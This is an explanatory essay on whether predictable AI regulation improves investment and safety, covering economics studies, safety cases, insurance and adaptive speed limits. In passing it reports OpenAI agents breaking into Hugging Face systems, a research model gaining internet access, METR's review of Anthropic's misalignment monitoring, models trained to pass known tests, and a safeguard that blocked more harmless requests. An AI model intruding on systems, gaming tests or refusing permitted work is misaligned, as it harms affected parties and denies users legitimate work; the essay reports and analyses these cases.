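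In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, warned that AI agents can do more damage as users give them more freedom and access to real systems, and that an accident could lead to lawsuits and tighter regulation. On this view, a company's own failures, or a competitor's, may bring about strict rules, so investors can't treat regulation as independent of what AI companies do.

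Investors had much besides regulation to consider when Anthropic sold its shares. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* interpreted the high price as a sign of broad enthusiasm for AI, despite the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and worries about a bubble. Enthusiasm on that scale could easily hide the effect of regulation, whether positive or negative.

### What clearer rules might have changed

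The AI boom shows that frontier companies will invest before the government settles the rules, but they might have invested more if the rules had been clearer. If clearer rules had raised the $3 trillion by a tenth, companies would have committed another $300 billion, and no one could detect that shortfall from the actual total alone.

Unpredictable rules might also change what companies spend money on. A company worried about sudden bans might build data centres, which it can rent out, rather than pay for a training run that is useless if officials block the model. It might build abroad, spend more on models for internal use and less on products for the public, or hire lawyers and lobbyists. Any of these choices could leave total spending unchanged while making it less useful. Clearer rules could also reduce spending if they were stricter than companies had expected.

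A better test would compare projects that depend heavily on American rules for frontier models with similar projects that don't, before and after June 2026. For example, if companies postponed new training clusters but kept building data centres for ordinary cloud customers, that would suggest the restrictions had an effect. But the June directive was strict as well as unexpected, so researchers would still have to separate the two effects. A law that published the criteria for blocking a model, without making them tougher than officials' existing practice, would be more informative.

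## Do predictable rules make companies invest more in safety?

Safety measures are investments too, and a company may put one off until it knows whether a rule will require it. Suppose a developer is building a data centre and could include hardware that makes a model's weights much harder to steal. The hardware costs $100 million during construction, or $180 million if the developer adds it after a rule requires it. A developer that considers only the cost of complying will include the hardware now only if it thinks the rule is more than 56% likely, because at a lower probability the expected cost of waiting is less than $100 million.

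If Congress sets a firm date for the rule two years from now, the company knows that it will need the hardware and installs the cheaper version now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it would do the same for any date within about six years. If the date is further off, the company does better to keep its money and pay the higher price later.

Most companies also want to prevent theft even if no rule requires it. If theft would cost this company $30 million on average before the rule took effect, it would install the hardware once it thought the rule was more than 39% likely.

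Settling the question early can also reduce safety, because Congress may decide against the rule. A company that thinks the rule is 70% likely installs the hardware while it is unsure. If Congress decides today, there is a 30% chance that it rejects the rule and the company leaves the hardware out. A company that thinks the rule is 50% likely doesn't install the hardware while it is unsure, so an early decision creates a 50% chance that it installs the hardware now. An early decision saves both companies money on average, but the public gains only if companies had thought the rule too unlikely to justify installing the hardware.

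### Power plants that waited for a court

The closest real test comes from coal-fired power plants. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that, from 2010, plants in eastern states would have to surrender two permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas went to court, arguing that their pollution did too little harm to other states to justify including them. Until the court ruled in December 2008, plants in those three states had more reason than others to doubt that the stricter rule would apply to them.

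Dorsey (2019), in *Waiting for the Courts*, compared the two groups. The plants in greater doubt bought less of the expensive pollution-control equipment and cut their pollution "13% less on average". Many of them installed the equipment after the court upheld the rule, and the delay added $124 million to the cost of compliance.

An earlier draft, *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017), shows what the plants did in the meantime. The main equipment was the scrubber, which removes sulphur from a plant's exhaust. Among generating units without a scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely than units elsewhere to have one by 2009. Some plants seem to have switched to low-sulphur coal, which costs more to run on but commits the owner to very little, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. In 2010, after the court kept Florida and Texas in the scheme,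 units there became more likely than others to install scrubbers. The court excused Minnesota, so plants there had saved money by waiting.

To check whether owners in the three states simply disliked spending money on clean air, Dorsey looked at companies that ran plants both inside and outside those states, and found the same pattern. Plants in the three states had also responded normally to an earlier sulphur rule.

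A harder problem is that the lawsuit made strict regulation less likely as well as less certain. A company that thinks a rule is only 50% likely expects weaker regulation on average than one that thinks it is 90% likely, and may spend less for that reason alone. The study is therefore good evidence that companies postpone expensive protection when they doubt that a rule will come, but weaker evidence that uncertainty itself causes the delay.

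Some of this probably carries over to AI. In the draft, the shortfall in pollution cuts was about three times as large at plants that sold power on the open market as at plants whose regulators set their prices and could let them charge customers for a scrubber. AI companies are more like the open-market plants, because no regulator guarantees their return. And just as plants could switch to low-sulphur coal, AI companies can take steps that are easy to reverse, such as blocking more requests or limiting who uses a model. Anthropic did something similar in June, when its improved safeguard began to block more harmless requests. Under uncertain rules, companies may rely on measures like these and postpone more permanent ones, such as secure data centres.

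The comparison fails partly because nobody can measure the danger of a frontier model the way a plant's owner could read a device's results off a meter. The owner could also buy a device that was known to work, whereas some of the safeguards a frontier model may need don't exist yet. A firm date might encourage research into those safeguards, but it can't make a company install them before they're invented.

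### When an early decision means more pollution

*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2023) studies a later rule and comes closer to separating the effect of uncertainty from that of strictness. In 2012 the EPA finalised limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants, to take full effect by 2016. Plants would have to install costly equipment or close. The paper estimates how likely owners thought enforcement was by comparing their decisions with those of owners in states that had their own, more settled mercury rules. The perceived chance of enforcement fell from 100% in 2012 to 43% in 2014, as opponents fought the rule in court, then rose to almost 100% by 2015.

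The researchers then simulated two versions of events, both with a 78% chance of enforcement, which was the average of the owners' estimates. The government announced its decision in 2012 in one version and in 2016 in the other. The rule was equally strict on average, so the difference between the versions is the effect of knowing sooner.

Knowing sooner raised the plants' expected profits by $930 million. It also raised expected pollution by an amount the researchers valued at $809 million to $2.2 billion. Many plants were near shutting down, and the threat of the rule made some of them close. An early decision gave those plants a 22% chance of learning that they could keep polluting, so fewer closed on average.

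This result comes from a simulation in a working paper, so it deserves less confidence than a direct observation. But it shows why predictability that benefits a company may harm the public. For example, an AI company might abandon a risky project, such as an agent that designs and runs its own biology experiments, because officials might later ban it. A clear promise not to ban such agents could revive the project.

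### A weak rule on the wrong company

A frontier developer often sells its model to other businesses, which adapt it for their own customers. A rule can apply to the developer, to the business that adapts the model, or to both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied how this choice affects safety. Suppose the second company is a specialist that turns the model into a medical screening tool. The companies and the regulator act in this order:

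1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and decides how much safety to pay for.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer still.

If either company withdraws, both earn nothing. In the simplest version of the model, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. The table shows what happens if the companies split the revenue equally.

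| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety the developer adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety the specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the product | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

With no rule, each company adds only 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer can't leave the work to the specialist, because if the developer did nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the revenue would halve.

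If a rule applies only to the specialist, the developer knows that the product will reach a safety level of 0.49 whatever the developer does, so it does no safety work and takes half the revenue. The specialist does all the work for almost no profit, which is still slightly better than withdrawing. The product ends up less safe than it would be without the rule. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies renegotiate how they divide the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49.

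The fall is tiny in this case, but a weaker standard can cause a larger one. By the same arithmetic, a standard of 0.38 would reduce the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.38. If the standard is below 0.375, the developer does better by ignoring it, and safety stays at 0.50. A standard above 0.50 can't reduce safety, because the companies wouldn't have reached it on their own.

Everyone in this model knows the rule in advance, so even a perfectly predictable rule can reduce safety. This happens when the rule requires slightly less than the companies would have done anyway and doesn't apply to the developer. A law that copies current practice could easily meet the first condition, and a policy of regulating AI only through existing laws for medicine, banking and other sectors might meet the second.

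When the standards apply to both companies, the product is twice as safe and both earn more. They couldn't have achieved this by agreement, because the specialist acts last and, once the developer had done its share, would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. The law requires the specialist to do its share, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for regulation.

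Companies also have a reason to care how long the rule will last. If the government repealed the specialist's standard after the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist would add only 0.25. The developer's profit would then be about 0.13, less than with no rules. A developer that expects a repeal therefore has reason to oppose a standard it would otherwise welcome.

### Why another model finds no such effect

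Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also studied a developer that sells a model to other businesses, but found that weak rules don't reduce safety. One of Tsoy's examples is a group of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot might give someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. The companies act in this order:

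1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The agencies pay for accidents and the developer doesn't, but a safer model saves the agencies money, so the developer can charge more for it.

Each agency has a safety target, which depends on what accidents and training cost it, and adds whatever training is needed to reach that target. If the developer does less, the agencies do more, and the chatbot is as safe as before. A legal standard below the target changes nothing, because the agencies were already going to exceed it. In contrast, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 however much the developer has done, unless a rule makes it do more.

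The timing of the negotiation matters too. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee after training the AI. If it has skimped on safety, the agencies have to spend more themselves, so they pay a lower fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before anyone does any work, so the developer can skimp without losing its share. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

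Which model is more realistic depends on the contract and the customer. A bank with its own engineers can test an AI system and fix some of its faults before agreeing a price, but a small clinic that has signed a long contract probably can't.

Tsoy finds a different problem. The developer's training helps every agency, but the developer receives only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may do too little. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription, the developer captures half the benefit, and doubling its own contribution to safety takes four times as much training. It will then do only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit. If the agencies fill the gap, the main result is waste, because each pays separately for work the developer could have done once. If they rely entirely on the developer, the chatbot may be less safe.

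A minimum standard for the agencies raises safety if it is above their own target. A standard for the developer makes it do more for safety, and although the agencies may then do less, total safety doesn't fall. If either standard is very strict, the agencies may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but leaves out catastrophes, which are the main reason for regulating frontier AI. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot gives bad advice, but it loses nothing if a stranger uses the same underlying model to design a pathogen. The agency therefore has no reason to pay for protection against such misuse, and it couldn't provide much even if it wanted to. Market incentives to prevent catastrophes are thus likely to be much weaker than the incentives in either model, which makes a standard that applies to the developer more important.

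The two models show that a fully predictable rule can raise safety, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on how strict it is and which companies it covers. Neither tests predictability directly, because both assume that companies know the rules and that officials enforce them perfectly.

### Could insurers set the rules?

Insurers might supply steady safety requirements even if Congress kept changing the rules. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has good reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether this could work for frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but the company didn't fund the research.

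Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and that they are most likely to do so where companies already had poor incentives.

One such case is a company that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its average loss is only $100 million. It wouldn't spend $300 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger. If the law made it buy $50 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be about $500 million a year, and the company would pay for the safeguard to avoid the premium. The largest developers are now worth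 far more than $10 billion, but a serious pandemic could still do more harm than any of them could pay for.

Trout finds other reasons the industry has weak incentives to invest in safety. Companies are racing for customers, and their rivals benefit from any safety research they publish. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, and young companies tend to have overconfident founders.

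Insurers elsewhere have a mixed record. Some have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by "box-checking" or hiding information. Trout therefore proposes a narrow insurance mandate, and rejects a broad requirement to buy ordinary cover. Under the proposal, a specialised insurer would cover a few major developers against catastrophes that normal policies exclude. Ideally the developers would own this insurer jointly, but none could insure itself through a company that it alone controlled.

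Insurance might be more predictable than an official with discretion. The contract sets out the conditions and which company decides, and a customer can sue if a claim is rejected. An insurer that grows more worried can also raise its price, for example by 10%, which a developer can absorb more easily than a sudden ban.

But insurance policies usually last about a year, so the conditions could change at every renewal. If the law required cover and only one insurer sold it, that insurer could stop a company from operating by refusing to renew, which would give it much the same power as a licensing agency. If the developers owned the insurer, they would help decide whether their rivals could stay in business. The insurer would also have to price disasters that have never happened.

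### What OpenAI did without a legal duty

A company may do a good deal of safety work when no law requires it, as OpenAI did. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on tasks for long periods and had given to some of its staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests hadn't caught. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to write new tests.

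In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. It also introduced automated monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the training run or test. The monitoring increases the computing power needed during development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

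A longer list of changes followed in the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

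OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties under California's disclosure law and the EU AI Act, and covers some internal uses of its models as well as public ones. But no law required OpenAI to stop training in September.

These steps don't show that rules are unnecessary, because OpenAI took each of them after something had gone wrong. This was like adding the hardware after construction in the data centre example. If officials had known to ask for the monitoring, a rule with a firm date might have led OpenAI to install it before its agents reached another company's systems. OpenAI may also have acted partly because it expected regulation, in which case the prospect of rules was already having an effect.

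Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. A rival with the same chips could do a fifth more training by leaving out the monitoring. If competition became closer, OpenAI would be under pressure to drop its monitoring too, and no law would stop it. A requirement that applied to every frontier company would remove most of that pressure.

In response to the August pause, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that doesn't pause may be safer than one that does, or it may have noticed fewer problems. Customers and officials can't tell which without evidence from outside the company.

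### An outside check on Anthropic

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, provided some of that evidence on 20 October. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But METR based this judgment mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

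METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic would have complied with a law that required only a published risk report. Even Anthropic's June framework, which is considerably stricter, might not have allowed officials to act. METR found that the risk was probably low but that the argument for this conclusion was poor, and a poor argument isn't clearly among the framework's four grounds for action. Officials may therefore be unable to act when the evidence for safety is weak but nobody has yet shown that the model is dangerous.

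In its review, METR, an outside evaluator, judged the monitoring less favorably than readers of the public report alone would have. Companies could plan for a rule that gave evaluators access to unpublished evidence just as easily as for one that required a report, and officials would learn more.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics object that predictable rules encourage companies to do only what the rules require. Suppose a law names ten dangerous abilities that developers must test for. Before the law, a company's safety team spent half its time looking for problems that nobody had thought of. Now it spends nearly all its time preparing for the ten tests, because only those can delay a launch. The model's scores improve, but the team is less likely to find a danger that the law doesn't name.

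There is some evidence that companies can comply with predictable rules without becoming safer. OpenAI's existing tests all missed the failures it reported in July, so a law that required exactly those tests would not have stopped the model. Insurers have sometimes rewarded paperwork over precaution, as critics of insurance discussed by Trout point out. And a developer that trains a model repeatedly against a known test may teach it to pass that test without making it safer.

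One reply is that officials could keep the test tasks secret but tell companies which abilities they will test, what score is too dangerous and when the results will arrive. A company could still plan its launch, but it would have to make the model safe against the whole range of tasks that officials might choose. The June executive order, by contrast, keeps the threshold itself classified. Officials could also revise the tests as they learned more, provided that companies knew when and how revisions would happen.

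Safety cases are another way to avoid this problem. A developer that has to argue that its whole system is safe can't just meet a list of requirements, because a reviewer can ask about any danger the argument leaves out. But the developer is less certain of the result. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of its reasoning, which the company could hardly have predicted from a published standard.

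Defenders of checklists can also point to companies that would otherwise test nothing. Ten compulsory tests are a clear improvement for those companies, even if the tests miss something. The argument is weaker for a careful company that already does more than the law requires, because it might cut back to the legal minimum.

Unpredictable regulation doesn't prevent box-ticking either. A company that can't tell what the rules require will try to guess what officials are worried about. In June, Anthropic improved the safeguard that officials had complained about, which was sensible but didn't show whether the officials had picked the right one. A company that remains liable for harm after passing every test has a better reason to look for dangers the tests don't cover, at least for damages up to the amount it could afford to pay.

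## Can rules be predictable and still respond to new dangers?

A law that lists specific tests doesn't address dangers that nobody has found yet. Defenders of discretion would let officials deal with such dangers as they see fit, and they have a good case for frontier AI.

### The case for discretion

New dangers can appear within days. Suppose someone discovers on a Friday that a popular chatbot will help people take over the controls of water-treatment plants. An official with the power to act case by case could have the model taken offline by evening, while an agency that has to propose a rule and collect comments for sixty days couldn't do anything useful that weekend.

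Officials may also be unable to explain their decision in public. If they learned of the flaw by intercepting a foreign hacking group's messages, publishing the evidence would reveal the interception to the group. A precise description of the flaw would also show other attackers how to exploit it.

Published thresholds encourage companies to stay just below them. If a developer's duties begin at 10^26 training operations, it can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and improve the model in other ways, for example by giving it more computing time to answer each question. Officials who can judge the model as a whole can still apply those duties to it.

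Fixed rules can also go out of date quickly. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that the personal computer made the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping, mostly obsolete almost at once. They add that a regulatory regime, once in place, is harder to change than people expect. A country that writes detailed rules for today's chatbots may still be enforcing them when the danger comes from something else.

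But how well discretion works depends on the officials who use it. In the chatbot example, the official who acts on Friday needs staff who can find out by Monday whether the report is true. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for it, because it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. They warn that an unprepared government might harm the industry without helping the public.

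### The case for commitment

Officials who always do what is best at the time can leave everyone worse off. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that this can happen even if the officials share the public's aims and know exactly what their policies will do.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose houses there would be worth $10 million to their owners, a flood is certain to do $50 million of damage without a dam, and a dam costs $30 million. Nobody should build the houses. But once they exist, the government saves $20 million by building the dam, and the builders know it. So they build, the government pays for the dam, and society loses $20 million overall. If people believed the government would never build the dam, they would build elsewhere.

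A promise not to build the dam isn't time-consistent, because the government will want to break it once the houses are built. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause. People act today on what they expect officials to do later, but officials who decide after the houses are built have no reason to consider how those expectations influenced people's choices.

Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, the public would gain if every firm could copy it. But if a government cancelled patents for this reason, there would soon be fewer new inventions.

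An AI developer could do the equivalent of building on the flood plain by releasing a risky model quickly and signing up so many hospitals and banks that officials wouldn't dare withdraw it once they understood the risk. Or officials might wait until a company had spent money developing a model and then demand extra concessions, knowing that the company couldn't recover it. A company that expected this would spend less on its next model.

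In Kydland and Prescott's paper, officials know what each policy will do, so they know which promise to make. But nobody knows which future AI models will be dangerous, so a government that promised today to allow or forbid all of them would probably break its promise.

### A fixed procedure with an open outcome

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can direct officials to respond differently to different circumstances, as long as it sets out those responses in advance.

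For example, a law might give officials thirty days to test each new frontier model, using secret tasks from published categories. If the model gave a novice more than a stated amount of help with a cyberattack, only vetted customers could use it until the developer fixed the problem. If the results were unclear, officials could extend the testing once, by thirty days. Every January they could add categories, which would apply to models that developers began training afterward.

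A company couldn't predict its test results under this law, but it would know who decides, by when and on what grounds. Yearly revisions would keep the tests up to date. The law wouldn't help if a chatbot suddenly became dangerous, so the government would still need some emergency power.

Whoever writes such a law must also decide how widely a company may release a product while the evidence is coming in. Several economists have studied this question for technologies whose dangers nobody yet understands.

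### A two-year example

Suppose a new technology can reach any scale from 0 to 100, measured, for example, in millions of customers. Each year, each unit of scale brings society a benefit of 1 if the technology is safe or a loss of 1.5 if it is unsafe, and the two are equally likely. Nobody can reduce the scale later, because customers come to depend on the product, but a year at a scale of 20 reveals whether it is safe.

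The table shows the results of four policies over two years, without discounting the second year.

| Policy | First year, on average | Second year, if safe | Second year, if unsafe | Two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent cap of 20 | −5 | +20 | −30 | −10 |
| Full scale at once | −25 | +100 | −150 | −50 |
| Cap of 20 that rises to 100 only after good news | −5 | +100 | −30 | +30 |

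Society loses an average of 0.25 a year on each unit, so if officials could learn nothing, they should ban the technology. The cap that can rise does better than a ban because officials can use the first year to learn whether the technology is safe. Society loses 5 on average in that year. In the second, it gains 100 if the technology is safe and loses 30 if it isn't, an average gain of 35.

The permanent cap carries the same risk in the first year but doesn't change in response to what people learn. Apart from the ban, it is the most predictable of the four rules, yet it is worse than the ban.

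### Learning by waiting

In the example, people learn about the danger by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that people learn as time passes, no matter how few use it. If waiting a year were enough to reveal whether the technology in the example was safe, officials should ban it for the first year and then allow full-scale use if it was safe. This policy would yield an average of +50.

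Acemoglu and Lensman's own model is more gradual. A new technology makes output grow faster and can replace an old one in every sector of the economy. It may also have harmful uses that come to light suddenly, which they call a disaster. Some sectors then can't switch back to the old technology. For example, schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after discovering that they harm students' learning.

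Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. If μ is that estimate and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if one were coming, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). The best plan is to adopt AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to add the others as μ falls.

In their illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and it would take twenty years on average to arrive. The estimated chance falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and 3% after forty. Half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The best plan takes about forty years to reach every sector if the technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost sixty if it raises growth to 3.8%.

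Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more productive technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth increases the potential damage. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result depends on the damage being large. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

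Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but officials would need detailed information to set it. A single tax for all sectors would slow adoption without changing which sectors adopt first, and those might be the most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, which companies could easily plan for.

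The figures of forty and sixty years rest on guesses about the chance of a disaster and the speed of learning, so they are too uncertain to use as a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. They also say that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the case for delaying a technology depends heavily on whether officials can learn about its dangers by waiting. In Gans's main model, they can discover a danger only if people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If officials can also withdraw the technology when it proves harmful, they should release it fully at once, unless the danger seems so likely that they shouldn't release it at all.

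In the two-year example, a full release that officials could undo would bring an average gain of 25 instead of an average loss of 50. Society would lose 25 on average in the first year, then gain 100 in the second if the technology was safe and nothing if it wasn't.

When officials can't undo a release, Gans's advice depends on what they would have done with no chance to learn more. Officials who would have allowed everything should hold back a little in case bad news arrives. Those who would have banned the technology should sometimes allow some of it as an experiment, as the cap of 20 does in the example.

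Gans accepts that laboratory tests suit many products, such as drugs, but doubts that they work as well when the harm depends on how people respond. A short test might show that a chatbot lets students avoid work but miss the new ways of learning that students would develop over several years.

For frontier AI, the better way to learn probably depends on the danger. A laboratory can test whether a model finds flaws in software without releasing the model to the public. Public use would be too dangerous a way to find out whether a model can help someone start a pandemic. In the short article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans concedes that AI's unintended effects may be hard to reverse, and recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

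Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, turn this kind of experiment into a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a company may release its product to everyone or only to a limited group. After seeing the results of a limited release, it either approves a wider one or orders the company to withdraw the product. They note that Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it announced a restricted release of its Mythos model to learn about the risks.

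Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this rule to a tax because developers disagree about the danger and the regulator can't see what each one believes. Suppose a developer in the two-year example gets all the benefit of a safe technology, which is 1 a year from each unit, but bears only a fifth of the harm from an unsafe one, which is 0.3. If it thinks the technology is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it expects to gain 0.35 a unit, so a tax of 0.6 would discourage it from expanding. But a developer that was sure its product was harmless would expect to gain 1, so it would pay the tax and expand anyway. A limit on the number of users would stop both developers from expanding beyond it.

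If nobody can reverse the first release, the two-stage rule becomes a single decision to allow the product or forbid it. This seems to be true of open-weight models.

### What if the company knows more than the regulator?

A developer will usually learn about its model's dangers before officials do, and it may not tell them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy that gives the best result in the worst case, whatever the company knows. They find that it combines a fixed fee for taking part with a hard limit on scale, and adds no charge for growth below the limit. Scale could mean the computing used in training or how widely the product is released.

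They favour a hard limit over a steady tax because of a problem they call weak optimism. In the two-year example, society gains from a year's use only if the technology has more than a 60% chance of being safe, but the developer, which bears a fifth of the harm, gains if the chance is above 23%. If the developer's private evidence keeps its confidence between those figures, it will keep expanding when officials with the same evidence would stop. This could easily happen if the danger is a rare catastrophe, because each month without one is slightly reassuring.

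A tax would raise the 23%, but the developer might still become just confident enough to continue. In the worst cases that Koh and Sanguanmoo construct, society's losses are then unlimited. A hard limit stops the expansion however confident the developer is. Growth below the limit isn't taxed, so a developer that stops early isn't doing so to avoid tax and has probably found something that would worry officials too.

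Officials can change the limit, but only in response to what they have learned themselves. If a company says its model is safe, they should check the evidence before raising the limit.

### The adaptive speed limit

*Robust Technology Regulation* mostly deals with learning through use. A later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), combines this with learning by waiting. Learning through use is risky because nobody can reduce the scale of use if the news is bad, while waiting postpones the benefits.

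Learning from wide use can't always replace learning from long use, or vice versa. A month with 100 million users may reveal faults that five years with a thousand users wouldn't. But if a chatbot slowly weakened children's ability to write, people might notice only after many children had used it for several years. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let knowledge depend on both scale and time, without assuming that the two provide separate information.

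The recommended speed limit is a cap on scale in each period. Officials set it at the scale they would choose if they were running the technology themselves, with only the information they have. The company pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it. Officials raise the cap when the evidence is good enough and otherwise leave it where it is. In the two-year example, the cap is 20 in the first year. In the second year, it rises to 100 after good news and stays at 20 after bad news.

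#### Why the company's private knowledge does no harm

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company is at least as keen to expand as society is. If society's payoff is v, the company's is g(v), where g is an increasing, convex function. The company may bear less of the harm or receive more of the gain than society does.

If the company's private evidence makes it want to expand faster than the cap allows, the cap stops it, and society does as well as it would have with officials in charge. If the evidence makes the company go slower, the news must be bad enough to worry even a company that cares less about the harm than society does, so society also gains from the delay. A company may also slow down just to keep its options open, and the proof shows that society benefits from this too.

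The table compares the policies when the company in the example bears a fifth of the harm.

| Policy | Company knows no more than officials | Company already knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent cap of 20 | −10 | +20 |
| No cap | −50 | +100 |
| Adaptive cap | +30 | +60 |

A company that knows the technology is unsafe won't release it, because it would lose 0.3 a year on each unit, so society gains nothing. If the company knows the technology is safe, it expands to 20 units in the first year and 100 in the second, and society gains 120. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is +60.

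Having no cap would be the best policy if the company already knew the truth. But officials can't tell how much the company knows, and the adaptive cap guarantees them at least +30.

#### Why the regulator would keep to it

After the first year, officials will want to do what they promised. If the technology is safe, raising the cap to 100 brings another 80. If it is unsafe, raising the cap would lose another 120, so they leave it at 20. By contrast, with a permanent cap, society would forgo 80 if the technology proved safe, and nobody would believe officials would keep it.

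Other policies also guarantee +30, but officials wouldn't keep to them. Suppose officials also paid the company a bonus of 0.4 a year for each unit up to 20. A company that knew no more than officials would behave as before. But a company that knew the technology was unsafe would now release 20 units anyway, because the bonus is larger than its loss of 0.3. Society's average with a fully informed company would fall from +60 to +30. Officials would therefore want to cancel the bonus before the company acted.

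A tax below the cap can cause the opposite problem. It might lead a company with low profits to release nothing in the first year, and then nobody would learn whether the technology was safe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and leaves officials with no reason to change it later. The proof requires scale to rise in steps instead of continuously, which doesn't seem a serious restriction. They also find that the speed limit remains the best policy if people can make the technology safer in the meantime, for example through safety research, and if this is harder once the technology has spread. Anthropic's proposed research pause would similarly give people time to make the technology safer.

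The cap also avoids the flood-plain problem. A product can't spread to every hospital until officials have seen the evidence, so they don't have to threaten to withdraw one that every hospital already uses.

### Would it work for frontier AI?

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They weren't sure that AI needed such a limit yet, since in their view more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, before OpenAI paused training in August because of its agents' behaviour.

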